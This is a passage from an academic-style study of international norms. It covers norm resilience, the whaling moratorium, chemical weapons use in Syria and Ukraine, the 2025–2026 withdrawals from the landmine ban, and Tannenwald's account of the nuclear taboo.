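Percy and Sandholtz also make an empirical claim, that norms are resilient. If they are right, compliance should often recover after it declines, whereas Panke and Petersohn's mechanism implies that unpunished violations lead to more of them. So far, torture in the United States fits Percy and Sandholtz's account better, and targeted killing fits Panke and Petersohn's. The history of assassination suggests, however, that a few decades may be too short a time to judge the case of targeted killing.

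The laboratory evidence fits a middle position. Players stopped contributing and also came to think that others ought to contribute less, so the decline was more than a lapse in compliance. But they were ready to cooperate again in a new group. States may likewise become ready to cooperate again when a war ends or a new government takes office. García Iommi (2019) makes a related point about Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle, arguing that even an internalised norm remains open to dispute and that we shouldn't assume states will obey it almost automatically.

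### Disputes over application and over validity

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann try to predict which challenges endanger a norm. A dispute over application can leave the norm intact or strengthen it, because it settles what the norm requires in a new situation. A dispute over validity weakens the norm, because states question whether they owe one another this behaviour. The two scholars expect more disputes over application when a norm is vague and when it requires action, since a state can help people in many ways but can comply with a ban on gas only by not using it.

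Deitelhoff and Zimmermann use the responsibility to protect as their example of a norm that survived constant argument. All UN members endorsed it at a summit in 2005. Within a year some had second thoughts, and the Security Council reaffirmed it only after bitter negotiations. In 2011 the Council authorised force in Libya, and critics complained that an operation to protect civilians had become a campaign to overthrow the government. By their account, the Council then failed to agree on any resolution about the massacres in Syria. They argue that all these disputes were about how to apply the norm. Hardly anyone denied that a state must protect its people or that others should step in when it fails to, and in 2009 the great majority of the General Assembly declined to reopen the agreement.

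This assessment seems too generous. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann include fairly high compliance among their own conditions for a stable norm, and they admit that states have applied this one inconsistently. A government can easily endorse a duty that it expects never to carry out. The absence of objections shows that the principle was respectable, but it gave people in the Syrian city of Hama very little protection.

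Whaling is the contrasting case. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, with exceptions for indigenous communities and scientific research. Campaigners had helped secure the required three-quarters majority by encouraging countries without whaling fleets to join the commission. The United States threatened to restrict fish imports from countries that kept whaling, and by the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped.

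At first, the disputes were about how the moratorium applied. Japan said its catches were for science and its critics called this a pretence, but both accepted that the moratorium was in force. During the 1990s, the objections shifted to the ban itself. Supporters had justified it as a temporary measure while scientists counted the whales, and some populations, such as minke whales, turned out not to be endangered. Norway and Iceland defended the sustainable use of all natural resources. Several Caribbean and African states with little interest in whaling objected to rich countries deciding what other people could eat. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006. Japan recruited friendly countries to the commission, as the campaigners had done, and in 2006 the commission passed a resolution in favour of whaling. The resolution could not lift the ban because lifting it, like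 adopting it, required three-quarters of the votes.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann partly blame the campaigners. American threats and attacks on whaling ships by groups such as Sea Shepherd caused resentment in all three countries, and whaling became a matter of national principle just as people there were eating less whale meat. This resembles the experiments in which punishment loses its effect if it looks selfish. The theory that norms die because nobody punishes violators doesn't account for such cases, since here punishment helped turn a dispute over the norm's application into one over its validity.

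The case also shows that a norm can lose support before many states break it. Norway and Iceland together caught 516 minke whales in 2012, a small number by historical standards. Pro-whaling states had mostly tried to change the rules from inside the commission, as Panke and Petersohn (2016) would expect where a norm has its own organisation. But the whaling ban may be a poor example of an established norm in decline. Bailey (2008) argues in *Arrested Development* that the ban never became institutionalised, partly because it was ambiguous and conflicted with other powerful norms.

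A later book, *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023), extends the comparison to torture, the duty to prosecute international crimes and two historical cases. It supports the original claim but adds that disputes over how to apply a norm are harmless only if they do not become permanent. In the modern cases, challengers turned against the norm itself when they thought international institutions had treated them unfairly, while in the historical cases the challengers' power mattered more.

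The American memoranda on torture did not reject the ban but argued that it did not cover the methods in question. This was formally a dispute over application, yet little of the norm would have been left if other governments had accepted the argument. Germany abandoned the submarine rule in a similar way, by claiming one exception after another. A state that wants to escape a norm has good reason to argue about application even if its real objection is to the norm itself, because it will meet less resistance. The response of other states and institutions is therefore a better indication of whether a norm is decaying than the form of the argument.

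Deitelhoff and Zimmermann recommend having a body that can settle what a norm requires, and the whaling commission had none. In 2014 the International Court of Justice took on that role and ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for scientific research. Japan cancelled its next Antarctic hunt, then returned with a smaller programme. In 2018 the commission voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal to allow commercial whaling again. Japan left the commission the following year, stopped hunting whales in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

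## Chemical weapons and landmines since 2012

In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty that bans antipersonnel landmines, and explained why. Japan had done much the same when it left the whaling commission to resume commercial whaling. Syria, by contrast, joined a treaty and violated it. In 2013 it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty that bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons, but it kept using them and denied every attack.

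It isn't obvious whether denying a violation or lawfully withdrawing from a treaty does more harm to a norm. A government that denies a violation can still endorse the rule, while one that withdraws breaks no promise but tells everyone that the rule no longer suits it.

### Syria and the inspectors

In August 2012 President Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a red line. A year later, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area on the edge of Damascus. The American government put the death toll at more than 1,400. The Syrian government blamed the rebels, and the UN inspectors who confirmed the use of sarin had no mandate to say who had fired it.

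The United States prepared to bomb Syria in response. Britain's parliament voted against joining in, Obama asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give, and Russia proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014. By then its helicopters had begun dropping chlorine. Syria could lawfully keep chlorine, which is used to purify drinking water, but the convention bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon.

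A joint inquiry by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, found that the Syrian government had used sarin in April 2017 and chlorine repeatedly, and that the Islamic State group had used mustard gas. Russia vetoed the joint mission, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. In June 2018 the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify the perpetrators itself. Its investigators have since published five reports, most recently OPCW (2026).

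| Attack | Place | Chemical | Who the investigators blamed | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Marea | Mustard gas | Islamic State | February 2024 |
| October 2016 | Kafr Zeita | Chlorine | Syrian air force | January 2026 |
| March 2017 (three attacks) | Ltamenah | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force | April 2020 |
| February 2018 | Saraqib | Chlorine | Syrian air force | April 2021 |
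| April 2018 | Douma | Chlorine | Syrian air force | January 2023 |

The quickest of these reports came out three years after the attack. In Kafr Zeita, a helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine near a hospital, injuring 35 people the investigators could name and dozens of others. The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. They also studied corrosion inside the cylinder and the loss of zinc from its brass valve, and used the chemical data to assess whether somebody had staged the attack. They found "reasonable grounds to believe" the air force was responsible, a lower standard than a criminal court would require.

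Foreign governments tried several punishments. In April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the Shayrat air base, which it blamed for the sarin attack that month. An aircraft from the same base had dropped sarin on Ltamenah a few days earlier, according to OPCW findings quoted in Al-Bab (2020). A year later the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in response to the attack on Douma. In 2021 the convention's members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote.

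The 2017 missile strikes did not end the Syrian government's chemical attacks, since those on Saraqib and Douma came later. Reports of new attacks became rare after the 2018 strikes. Those strikes were larger and may have deterred the government, but it had also just recaptured the suburbs of Damascus and had less use for gas.

President Assad fled in December 2024, and the new authorities gave the OPCW's investigators full access to the country for the first time. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports. Syria's original declaration and its denials had therefore been false.

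### Poisonings and tear gas

Two other governments faced accusations of using nerve agents against individuals. In February 2017 two women smeared VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. In March 2018 attackers put a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents from the Soviet weapons programme, on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after spraying herself with the poison from a discarded perfume bottle. Another Novichok nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. North Korea and Russia denied any involvement.

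More than twenty countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats over the Salisbury attack. The attack also led to a more precise rule in November 2019, when members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to the list of chemicals under the tightest controls. They decided by consensus, so Russia agreed to list a type of poison that it denied having used.

In Ukraine, most of the allegations concern CS, a common tear gas. The convention lets police use it on crowds but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare, for example to drive soldiers out of a trench and into the line of fire. In 2024 the OPCW confirmed that CS had been used in Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). In November 2026, at Ukraine's request, the OPCW published a Ukrainian investigation that blamed Russian troops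 for an attack near the village of Illinka in September 2024, according to the news agency Ukrinform. Ukraine has documented more than 14,000 such cases, according to UNN, another Ukrainian agency. Both that figure and the finding that Russia was responsible come from one side in the war.

Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, replied that the 79-page report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The same week, the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) quoted him as accusing Ukraine of using toxic chemicals. At a meeting on the chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War, he also said that Japan had a "legal and moral obligation" to destroy them (Xinhua, 2026, *Roundup*). More than thirty countries demanded that Russia stop using toxic chemicals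 and tear gas in the war (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*).

### Whether denial preserves the norm

None of these governments has argued that chemical weapons are acceptable. Syria dismissed the finding on Saraqib as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. Russia accuses Ukraine of the same offence, which would be pointless if it thought nobody cared about the rule.

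The history of tear gas suggests that the norm against chemical weapons has become stronger in one respect. American forces openly used CS, a type of tear gas, in Vietnam, and Washington argued that the 1925 Geneva Protocol did not cover it. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention settled that dispute over how the norm applied. Russia could still argue that CS is harmless and that police use it every day, but it instead denies using CS in war, presumably because it expects the old argument to fail.

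Denial is weaker evidence when a government denies almost everything. In 2015 Assad told the BBC that his army did not use barrel bombs, although many videos showed helicopters dropping them. He also had a practical reason to deny using gas, since an admission would have invited more air strikes. But that danger existed only because other governments cared about the norm, so his denials are better evidence of how he expected those governments to react than of what he believed.

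Denial also does harm because, to make it believable, a government has to discredit the people who establish the facts. Russia vetoed the joint inquiry, and in April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers whom it had caught trying to hack into the OPCW's network. The chemical convention has the kind of ruling body that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann recommend, and that body can also investigate violations. But its votes on Syria split the membership, which makes its findings easier for the accused to dismiss.

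Panke and Petersohn would expect violations that go largely unpunished to encourage others. There is some sign of this. In 2025, for example, the United States accused Sudan's government of having used chemical weapons the year before, which Sudan denied. But people have not stopped describing the use of chemical weapons as a violation, which is the last step in their account. The ban on possession has even grown stronger, since in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that countries had declared. Syria's cooperation after Assad fits Percy and Sandholtz's view that norms recover, because the new government could return to a rule that the old one had never rejected. But this recovery required a change of regime and came too late to help the people of Douma.

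### A ban made outside the consensus forum

By the mid-1990s, talks under the CCW had produced only modest limits on antipersonnel mines, because every member had to agree and the states that used mines most would not accept stricter ones. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, held a conference in Ottawa with 50 states and 24 observers. At the end he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) cites a Canadian parliamentary study that attributes the resulting treaty to an alliance of small and middle powers, a working partnership with campaigners, and the decision to bypass the consensus rule.

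Finnemore and Sikkink count 60 states in support of a landmine ban by May 1997, about a third of all states, and treat this as the tipping point. On 3 and 4 December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, but only Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified it at the same time. Ratification, unlike signing, makes a treaty binding. Finnemore and Sikkink mistakenly write that 124 states ratified it that month. The treaty needed 40 ratifications to enter into force. It entered into force in March 1999, a record speed for a multilateral arms treaty.

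The mistake matters for the theory because it makes the cascade, which was real but took years, look faster and firmer than it was. Many states signed on 3 December partly because it was the first day they could. Some then took years to ratify. Poland signed in 1997 and ratified in 2012, and the Marshall Islands, the last signatory to ratify, did so in March 2025, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey.

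The treaty forbids its members to use, make, keep or transfer antipersonnel mines under any circumstances, and it allows no reservations. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, totaling more than 55 million mines, and that the number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

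The ban also seems to have influenced states that stayed out. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) notes that the United States used antipersonnel mines only once in the years that followed, in Afghanistan in 2002, and made no new ones. It fought long wars in that period, but mostly against insurgents, so it had little need for minefields.

### The exits of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania was the first of the five countries to leave a weapons ban, starting with the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which had followed the example of the mine ban. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave unexploded ones behind. The Lithuanian parliament voted to leave the convention in July 2024, arguing that Russia used these weapons and that Lithuania needed them to defend itself. The government gave notice that September, and on 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first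 country to leave the convention. Humanitarian organisations warned that other countries might follow and that other treaties might be next.

Twelve days later, ministers from the Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban. Finland's prime minister announced in April that Finland also intended to leave. The treaty requires six months' notice.

| State | Joined the mine ban | Gave notice | Left |
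|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five border Russia. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes them citing the "security situation in our region". Their governments said they would still respect the laws of war and protect civilians. Clinton made a similar argument about Korea in 1997, when the negotiators in Oslo refused to make an exception for a dangerous border.

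Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the treaty a withdrawal cannot take effect while the country is at war. Instead, in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty. Its foreign ministry says that Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". According to UN News (2025), there were already signs that Ukraine was using mines, some apparently dropped by drones. The United States had decided in late 2024 to supply it with antipersonnel mines. Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) calls both Ukraine's use of mines and its attempted suspension grave breaches of the treaty.

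When the members met in Geneva in December 2025, they responded more firmly to Ukraine's suspension than to the five withdrawals. Their final report stated that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They expressed "regret" over the withdrawals and called them a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this response was too weak. None of these five critics is in NATO, whereas some other delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns. This fits Opp's suspicion that friends are reluctant to punish one another, though Norway, a NATO ally, publicly regretted Finland's decision, and Canada has said that the treaty does not allow Ukraine's suspension.

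The firmer line on Ukraine makes sense, because if members could suspend a weapons ban whenever they were at war, it would apply only in peacetime, when nobody needs it. By contrast, a state that withdraws in peacetime with six months' notice does not weaken the commitment of the states that remain.

### Which theories fit the exits

Panke and Petersohn (2016) predict that a precise norm will die in a changing environment if its challengers are stronger than its defenders. The mine ban is extremely precise, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed the environment for its neighbours. The treaty bans mines "under any circumstances", so Finland could not claim an exception for its eastern border and had to leave the treaty before it could lay any. However, the challengers were weak, with five states against more than 160. They withdrew without trying to renegotiate the ban, which still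 binds the other members.

The theory that unpunished violations lead to more violations fits less well. Russia never joined the ban, and by Ukraine's account it had used mines extensively since 2014, yet its neighbours stayed in the treaty for another decade. They decided to leave once an invasion seemed possible. Mines slow an attacker whether or not the attacker uses them too, so the five states had a reason to want them largely regardless of Russia's own use. The simpler explanation is that mines had become more militarily useful to them.

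It is harder to say whether Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions convention encouraged the others to leave the mine ban treaty. The timing suggests it did, since the joint recommendation on mines came less than two weeks after that exit took effect, and no government had punished Lithuania for it. But all five countries faced the same threat and might have acted together anyway. The other four, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland, had never joined the cluster munitions convention, so there is no way to see whether they would have followed Lithuania out of it.

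The five states that left the mine ban had also joined it late. More than 120 states joined before any of them did, and Finland and Poland were the last members of the European Union to join. High thresholds may explain part of the pattern, but the five probably joined late because they border Russia, which is also why they left.

The withdrawals resemble a dispute over validity more than Syria's conduct does, but the five states reject only the absolute ban, not the duty to protect civilians from mines. They are still parties to the CCW's 1996 rules on fencing and self-destruction. Percy and Sandholtz would say that the norm has shrunk to an older, milder version. The difference would matter considerably to a farmer near a future minefield on the Polish border.

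### How far the exits have spread

By late November 2026 no other state had left the mine ban. It had 166 members before the withdrawals took effect and 162 after five states left and Lebanon joined. Norway, the only other NATO member with a land border with Russia, has stayed, and so has Belarus. No country had followed Lithuania out of the cluster munitions convention, although *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports threats of new purchases of cluster munitions that summer.

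Measures other than treaty membership look worse. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. The United States, which has no land border with Russia, lifted its geographic limits on using them in December 2025, before most of the withdrawals from the treaty had taken effect. Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition found new use by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in a dozen other countries. Of those five states, only Ukraine belongs to the treaty.

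Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and links this to the new use, production and acquisition of mines. The withdrawals can have contributed little or nothing to that total. Half of the victims were in either Myanmar, where both sides in a civil war lay mines, or Syria, where refugees were returning to already contaminated land. None of the five withdrawing states is listed as having laid mines in the following year.

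## How the norm against using nuclear weapons arose

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Fear of retaliation accounts for part of this restraint, as it did for the restraint on using gas in Europe. But nuclear powers have held back even against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and a defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan. States without the bomb have even attacked states that had it, as China did in Korea in 1950 and Argentina in the Falkland Islands in 1982.

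Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that deterrence cannot explain such cases and that any explanation must include a moral inhibition, the nuclear taboo. She does not claim that it is the only cause or even the main one. Because the taboo is a belief, not just the fact that nobody uses the weapons, she needs evidence of what officials thought.

### Four American wars

Tannenwald looked for evidence of a norm in the records of four wars in which the United States could have used nuclear weapons without much fear of nuclear retaliation. If a norm influenced officials, some of them should have mentioned it alongside material considerations such as targets, stockpiles and the danger of a wider war. She calls the norm's effect instrumental when officials saw nothing wrong with the bomb but weighed other people's disapproval against using it, and substantive when they thought using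 it was simply wrong. She also asked whether those who wanted to use the bomb or those who did not had to justify their position.

In 1945 most people who knew about the atomic bomb assumed that the United States would use it once it was ready, though a few scientists and officials had moral doubts. The firebombing of Tokyo that March had already killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as the atomic bomb killed immediately at Hiroshima. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed "as legitimate as any other of the deadly explosive weapons". Tannenwald infers that no taboo existed at the time. Her later article, *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005), describes an early sign of change. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered a halt to further atomic attacks and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people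 was "too horrible".

Truman faced the question again in November 1950, when Chinese troops entered the Korean War and threatened the American-led forces with disaster. His senior military advisers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave military reasons against using the bomb. The stockpile was small, Korea offered few good targets, and an indecisive attack would make the weapon less frightening elsewhere. A State Department official warned that the world would react very differently to an atomic attack than to a conventional one with the same military results, because the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". At the end of the month Truman told reporters that its use was under active consideration. *Containing the Atom* (Pauly 2010) recounts that he also said commanders in the field would decide, which was untrue, and that the British prime minister, Clement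 Attlee, flew to Washington to plead with him.

Tannenwald doubts that the military reasons for not using the bomb were independent of the norm. Officers who favoured using it tended to see many more targets than those who opposed it. In March 1951 a research group reported many large targets, but found that American forces were unprepared to hit them with nuclear weapons. She attributes this lack of preparation partly to Truman's reluctance to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon, much as she and Price attribute armies' unreadiness for gas warfare to the norm against gas. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because an army might well be unready to use a five-year-old weapon on the battlefield for reasons unrelated to morality.

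Vietnam is a harder test, because by then the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons of many sizes. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that low-yield weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. He recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had played very little part in the decision not to use them. Officials did worry that China would send its army into the war, although the Joint Chiefs thought this less likely than the civilians did.

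Yet the civilians hardly discussed nuclear options. In 1964 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said he could not imagine a case in which they would be considered. A White House memorandum of September 1967 listed seven ways to speed up the war. It described the last, using low-yield nuclear weapons to create a wasteland in part of North Vietnam, as "virtually unthinkable". When North Vietnamese troops besieged the American base at Khe Sanh in early 1968, the American commander set up a secret group to study nuclear options, but Washington closed it down for fear of a leak.

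In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, which advised the Pentagon, described several imaginary weapons to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosion above the battlefield would drive metal projectiles into the target, so the target would suffer only conventional effects. In another, the nuclear explosion would take place in the United States. The planners rejected them all. Cohen concluded that the taboo was on setting off a nuclear explosive in war, regardless of its effects or location.

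Tannenwald infers that the taboo had become substantive for Kennedy's and Johnson's officials, meaning that they themselves believed using nuclear weapons was wrong. McNamara insisted in 1997 that world opinion had nothing to do with their restraint and that "we thought it was wrong". His statement is weak evidence, though, because thirty years later he risked nothing by condemning nuclear weapons. Documents from the 1960s are better evidence, but an official can call an option unthinkable without saying whether it would be immoral, useless or politically ruinous. Four scientists who studied the question for the Pentagon in 1967 concluded that nuclear weapons would bring no decisive military advantage in Vietnam, so the military case for them was weaker than Bundy suggests.

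President Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger helped draw up Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests that October. Tannenwald concludes that other people's abhorrence of nuclear weapons restrained him, and she sees little reason to think he would have refrained if he could have used them in secret. Her conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the protests were against the war in general and Kissinger denied that the government had ever considered using nuclear weapons in a crisis.

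Before the 1991 war over Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical ones, although his officials hinted in public that he might. His chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly explained, "we just don't do things like that", which is almost a textbook case of the logic of appropriateness. But the war is a poor test of the norm, because the United States could win without nuclear weapons. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also recalls in his memoirs a study which found that it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage a single Iraqi armoured division. Tannenwald replies that the United States had good conventional alternatives partly because the stigma on nuclear weapons had encouraged it to develop them, but she accepts that the nuclear stalemate with the Soviet Union would have encouraged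 this too.

The Gulf War also suggests that a taboo against one class of weapon may make others look acceptable. American forces used fuel-air explosives, which military officials compared to a small nuclear explosion, and the bombing of Iraq's electricity and water systems led to many civilian deaths from disease and lack of medical care.

### Who built the norm

In 1945 people could have come to see the atomic bomb as one more explosive, like the bombs dropped on Tokyo, or as a new poison gas. A group of atomic scientists raised the comparison with gas in June 1945, before anyone had used the bomb. When reports of radiation sickness arrived from Japan, the US War Department played them down, apparently because it feared the same comparison.

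Tannenwald gives much of the credit for the second outcome to people and governments without nuclear weapons. In its first resolution, in January 1946, the UN General Assembly sought to eliminate atomic weapons. In 1948 a UN commission grouped them with chemical and biological weapons in a new category, weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet Union, which relied more on its large army, campaigned for a ban on their use. In 1950 a communist-led peace council started a petition that, by Tannenwald's account, attracted 500 million signatures.

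The Western protest movement grew after 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb and people learned that such tests were scattering radioactive fallout around the world. Scientists and campaigners explained what radiation did to the body, so the bomb came to seem less like an explosive and more like a poison. By the mid-1950s, most Americans told pollsters that they opposed using nuclear weapons first.

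The American government was trying to create the opposite norm. In October 1953 it adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", and it moved many small ones to Europe. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, argued in speeches and articles that nuclear weapons need not cause vast destruction. In 1957 he admitted that world opinion was not ready to accept their use in local wars. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear testing.

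Dulles was a norm entrepreneur with the resources of the most powerful state in the world, but he failed to make using small nuclear weapons acceptable. This counts against Axelrod's idea that a norm starts more easily if it serves a powerful few. Public opinion may not have been the only reason he failed, though. The Soviet Union was acquiring hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles in the same years, so using small nuclear weapons was becoming more dangerous as well as more unpopular.

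From 1961, newly independent countries used their votes in the General Assembly to pass resolutions that called the use of nuclear weapons a crime against humanity. In Coleman's terms, they wanted a disjoint norm, one that would protect them and restrict others. Such norms are hard for the weak to obtain, but these states could offer to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as American officials wanted. The officials saw promises not to attack these states with nuclear weapons as a way to persuade them to join. The nuclear powers made such promises in 1978.

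The superpowers' own interests became important after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They set up a direct line between their leaders, and in 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences. Because this left each side exposed to retaliation, neither had much reason to strike first. Opp's instrumentality proposition fits this stage well, because both governments wanted to avoid a nuclear war and shared rules helped them do it. It fits the United States in the 1950s less well, because American leaders then thought the norm was against their interests.

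The norm also arose partly by chance. Truman disliked the bomb and kept it under civilian control. Tannenwald suggests that if Eisenhower had been president first, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

### Eisenhower in Korea and the rival explanations

Eisenhower took office in January 1953 determined to end the Korean War, and his National Security Council discussed nuclear weapons seven times that spring. In February he suggested that the area around Kaesong would make a good target. In March he agreed with Dulles that they would somehow have to destroy "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons". In May the council approved a plan for a major attack on China, with nuclear weapons, if the peace talks failed. A few weeks later China accepted terms, and an armistice followed in July.

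Scholars have proposed several other reasons why nuclear weapons stayed out of use, and we would expect different conversations in those meetings under each one.

| Explanation | What officials should have worried about | What they discussed in 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | A Soviet or Chinese counterattack | Eisenhower worried about Soviet air attacks on Japan, but the council still approved the plan |
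| Lack of military use | Too few bombs or targets | The Joint Chiefs doubted the bomb's value inside Korea but thought it "highly advantageous" outside |
| Fear of setting a precedent | Other states using nuclear weapons later | Very little |
| Tradition of non-use | Damage to reputation and alliances | A great deal, including whether relations with allies could recover |
| Nuclear taboo | The wrongness of using the bomb, in their own eyes or other people's | Dulles spoke of "this moral problem", which he wanted to remove |

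The last two rows are the most striking because Eisenhower and Dulles disliked the inhibition and had no obvious reason to invent it in private. Tannenwald points out that Eisenhower was trying to persuade his own advisers, which counts against some historians' suggestion that he talked tough to frighten his enemies. A purely material explanation therefore leaves out an inhibition that mattered to the people making the decision.

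It is harder to show that the norm prevented a nuclear attack. The council approved the plan despite the taboo, and China settled before anyone had to carry it out. Tannenwald accepts that this was partly a "nondecision" but argues that the norm gained time by discouraging casual use of the bomb. That seems right, but nobody knows what Eisenhower would have done if the talks had collapsed. He wrote in his memoirs that he had been ready to go ahead.

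The records are even less help in choosing between a taboo and a tradition, because both theories predict that leaders will worry about what others think. Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition?*, argues that the bomb's horrific effects damage the reputation of any state that uses it, so governments deter themselves and a habit of restraint develops. He thinks "taboo" is the wrong word for this habit, since people do not discuss breaking a real taboo, whereas nuclear states have military plans for doing so. His account still has some moral content, as his earlier book, *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), presents the tradition as an obligation that all nuclear states have respected. The political scientist Scott Sagan gives a more purely practical account, in which governments hold back mainly because they fear setting a precedent that others might follow.

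Tannenwald answers objections like Paul's by arguing that prohibitions are seldom absolute at first. They make exceptions harder to justify, and the prohibition on using nuclear weapons gradually ruled out most of the uses American planners had once considered, leaving only use as a last resort. This describes the history fairly, but it means conceding that the norm was not yet a taboo in the everyday sense.

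One way to separate the two would be to find cases in which using the bomb would not have hurt a state's reputation. If leaders still refused, they must have had another reason. Cohen's imaginary weapons come close, since their effects would have looked conventional, but the planners may have expected the truth to come out. Another way would be to see what happened after a violation. By Sagan's criterion, a taboo survives a violation, while a tradition breaks easily. Tannenwald argues that other states could treat an attack by terrorists or an outcast government as an aberration, and that the taboo could become stronger as a result. But she comes closer to Sagan's view than the word "taboo" suggests when she concedes that even a limited attack might destroy the norm, because there are few states and they have only weak means of containing the damage.

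### Mechanisms that the labels hide

Goddard and Larkin argue in *Nuclear Shibboleths* that the debate between "rationalist" and "normative" explanations has been too crude, because each label covers mechanisms that can have opposite effects. Much recent research sets the two explanations against each other, often in survey experiments such as *Atomic Aversion*, which found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons.

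Rationalist explanations distinguish the cost of retaliation from its credibility. If cost is what deters, states refrain from using nuclear weapons because retaliation would be so terrible that even a small chance of it is too much. If credibility is what deters, the enemy has to believe that the state it threatens would really retaliate. Eisenhower's policy of "massive retaliation" threatened an enormous cost, but critics doubted that the United States would risk its own destruction over a minor war.

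A simple inequality shows how the two can conflict. Suppose a government would gain G from using a nuclear weapon first. Let p be the chance that its enemy replies with nuclear weapons, and C the damage the reply would do. The government holds back if

p · C > G

Suppose a government would gain 50 from a nuclear attack, and its enemy has only very large weapons, which would do damage of 1,000 in reply. The enemy would probably be too frightened to use them, so the probability of retaliation is only 0.06. The expected loss is 60, just enough to deter the attack. Now suppose the enemy acquires smaller weapons that it would be much more willing to use, raising the probability to 0.5. If a reply with these weapons would do damage of 200, the expected loss rises to 100 and deterrence is stronger. If it would do damage of only 40, the expected loss falls to 20 and deterrence fails. These numbers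 are invented, but they show why fear of retaliation is not a sufficient explanation of how governments behave.

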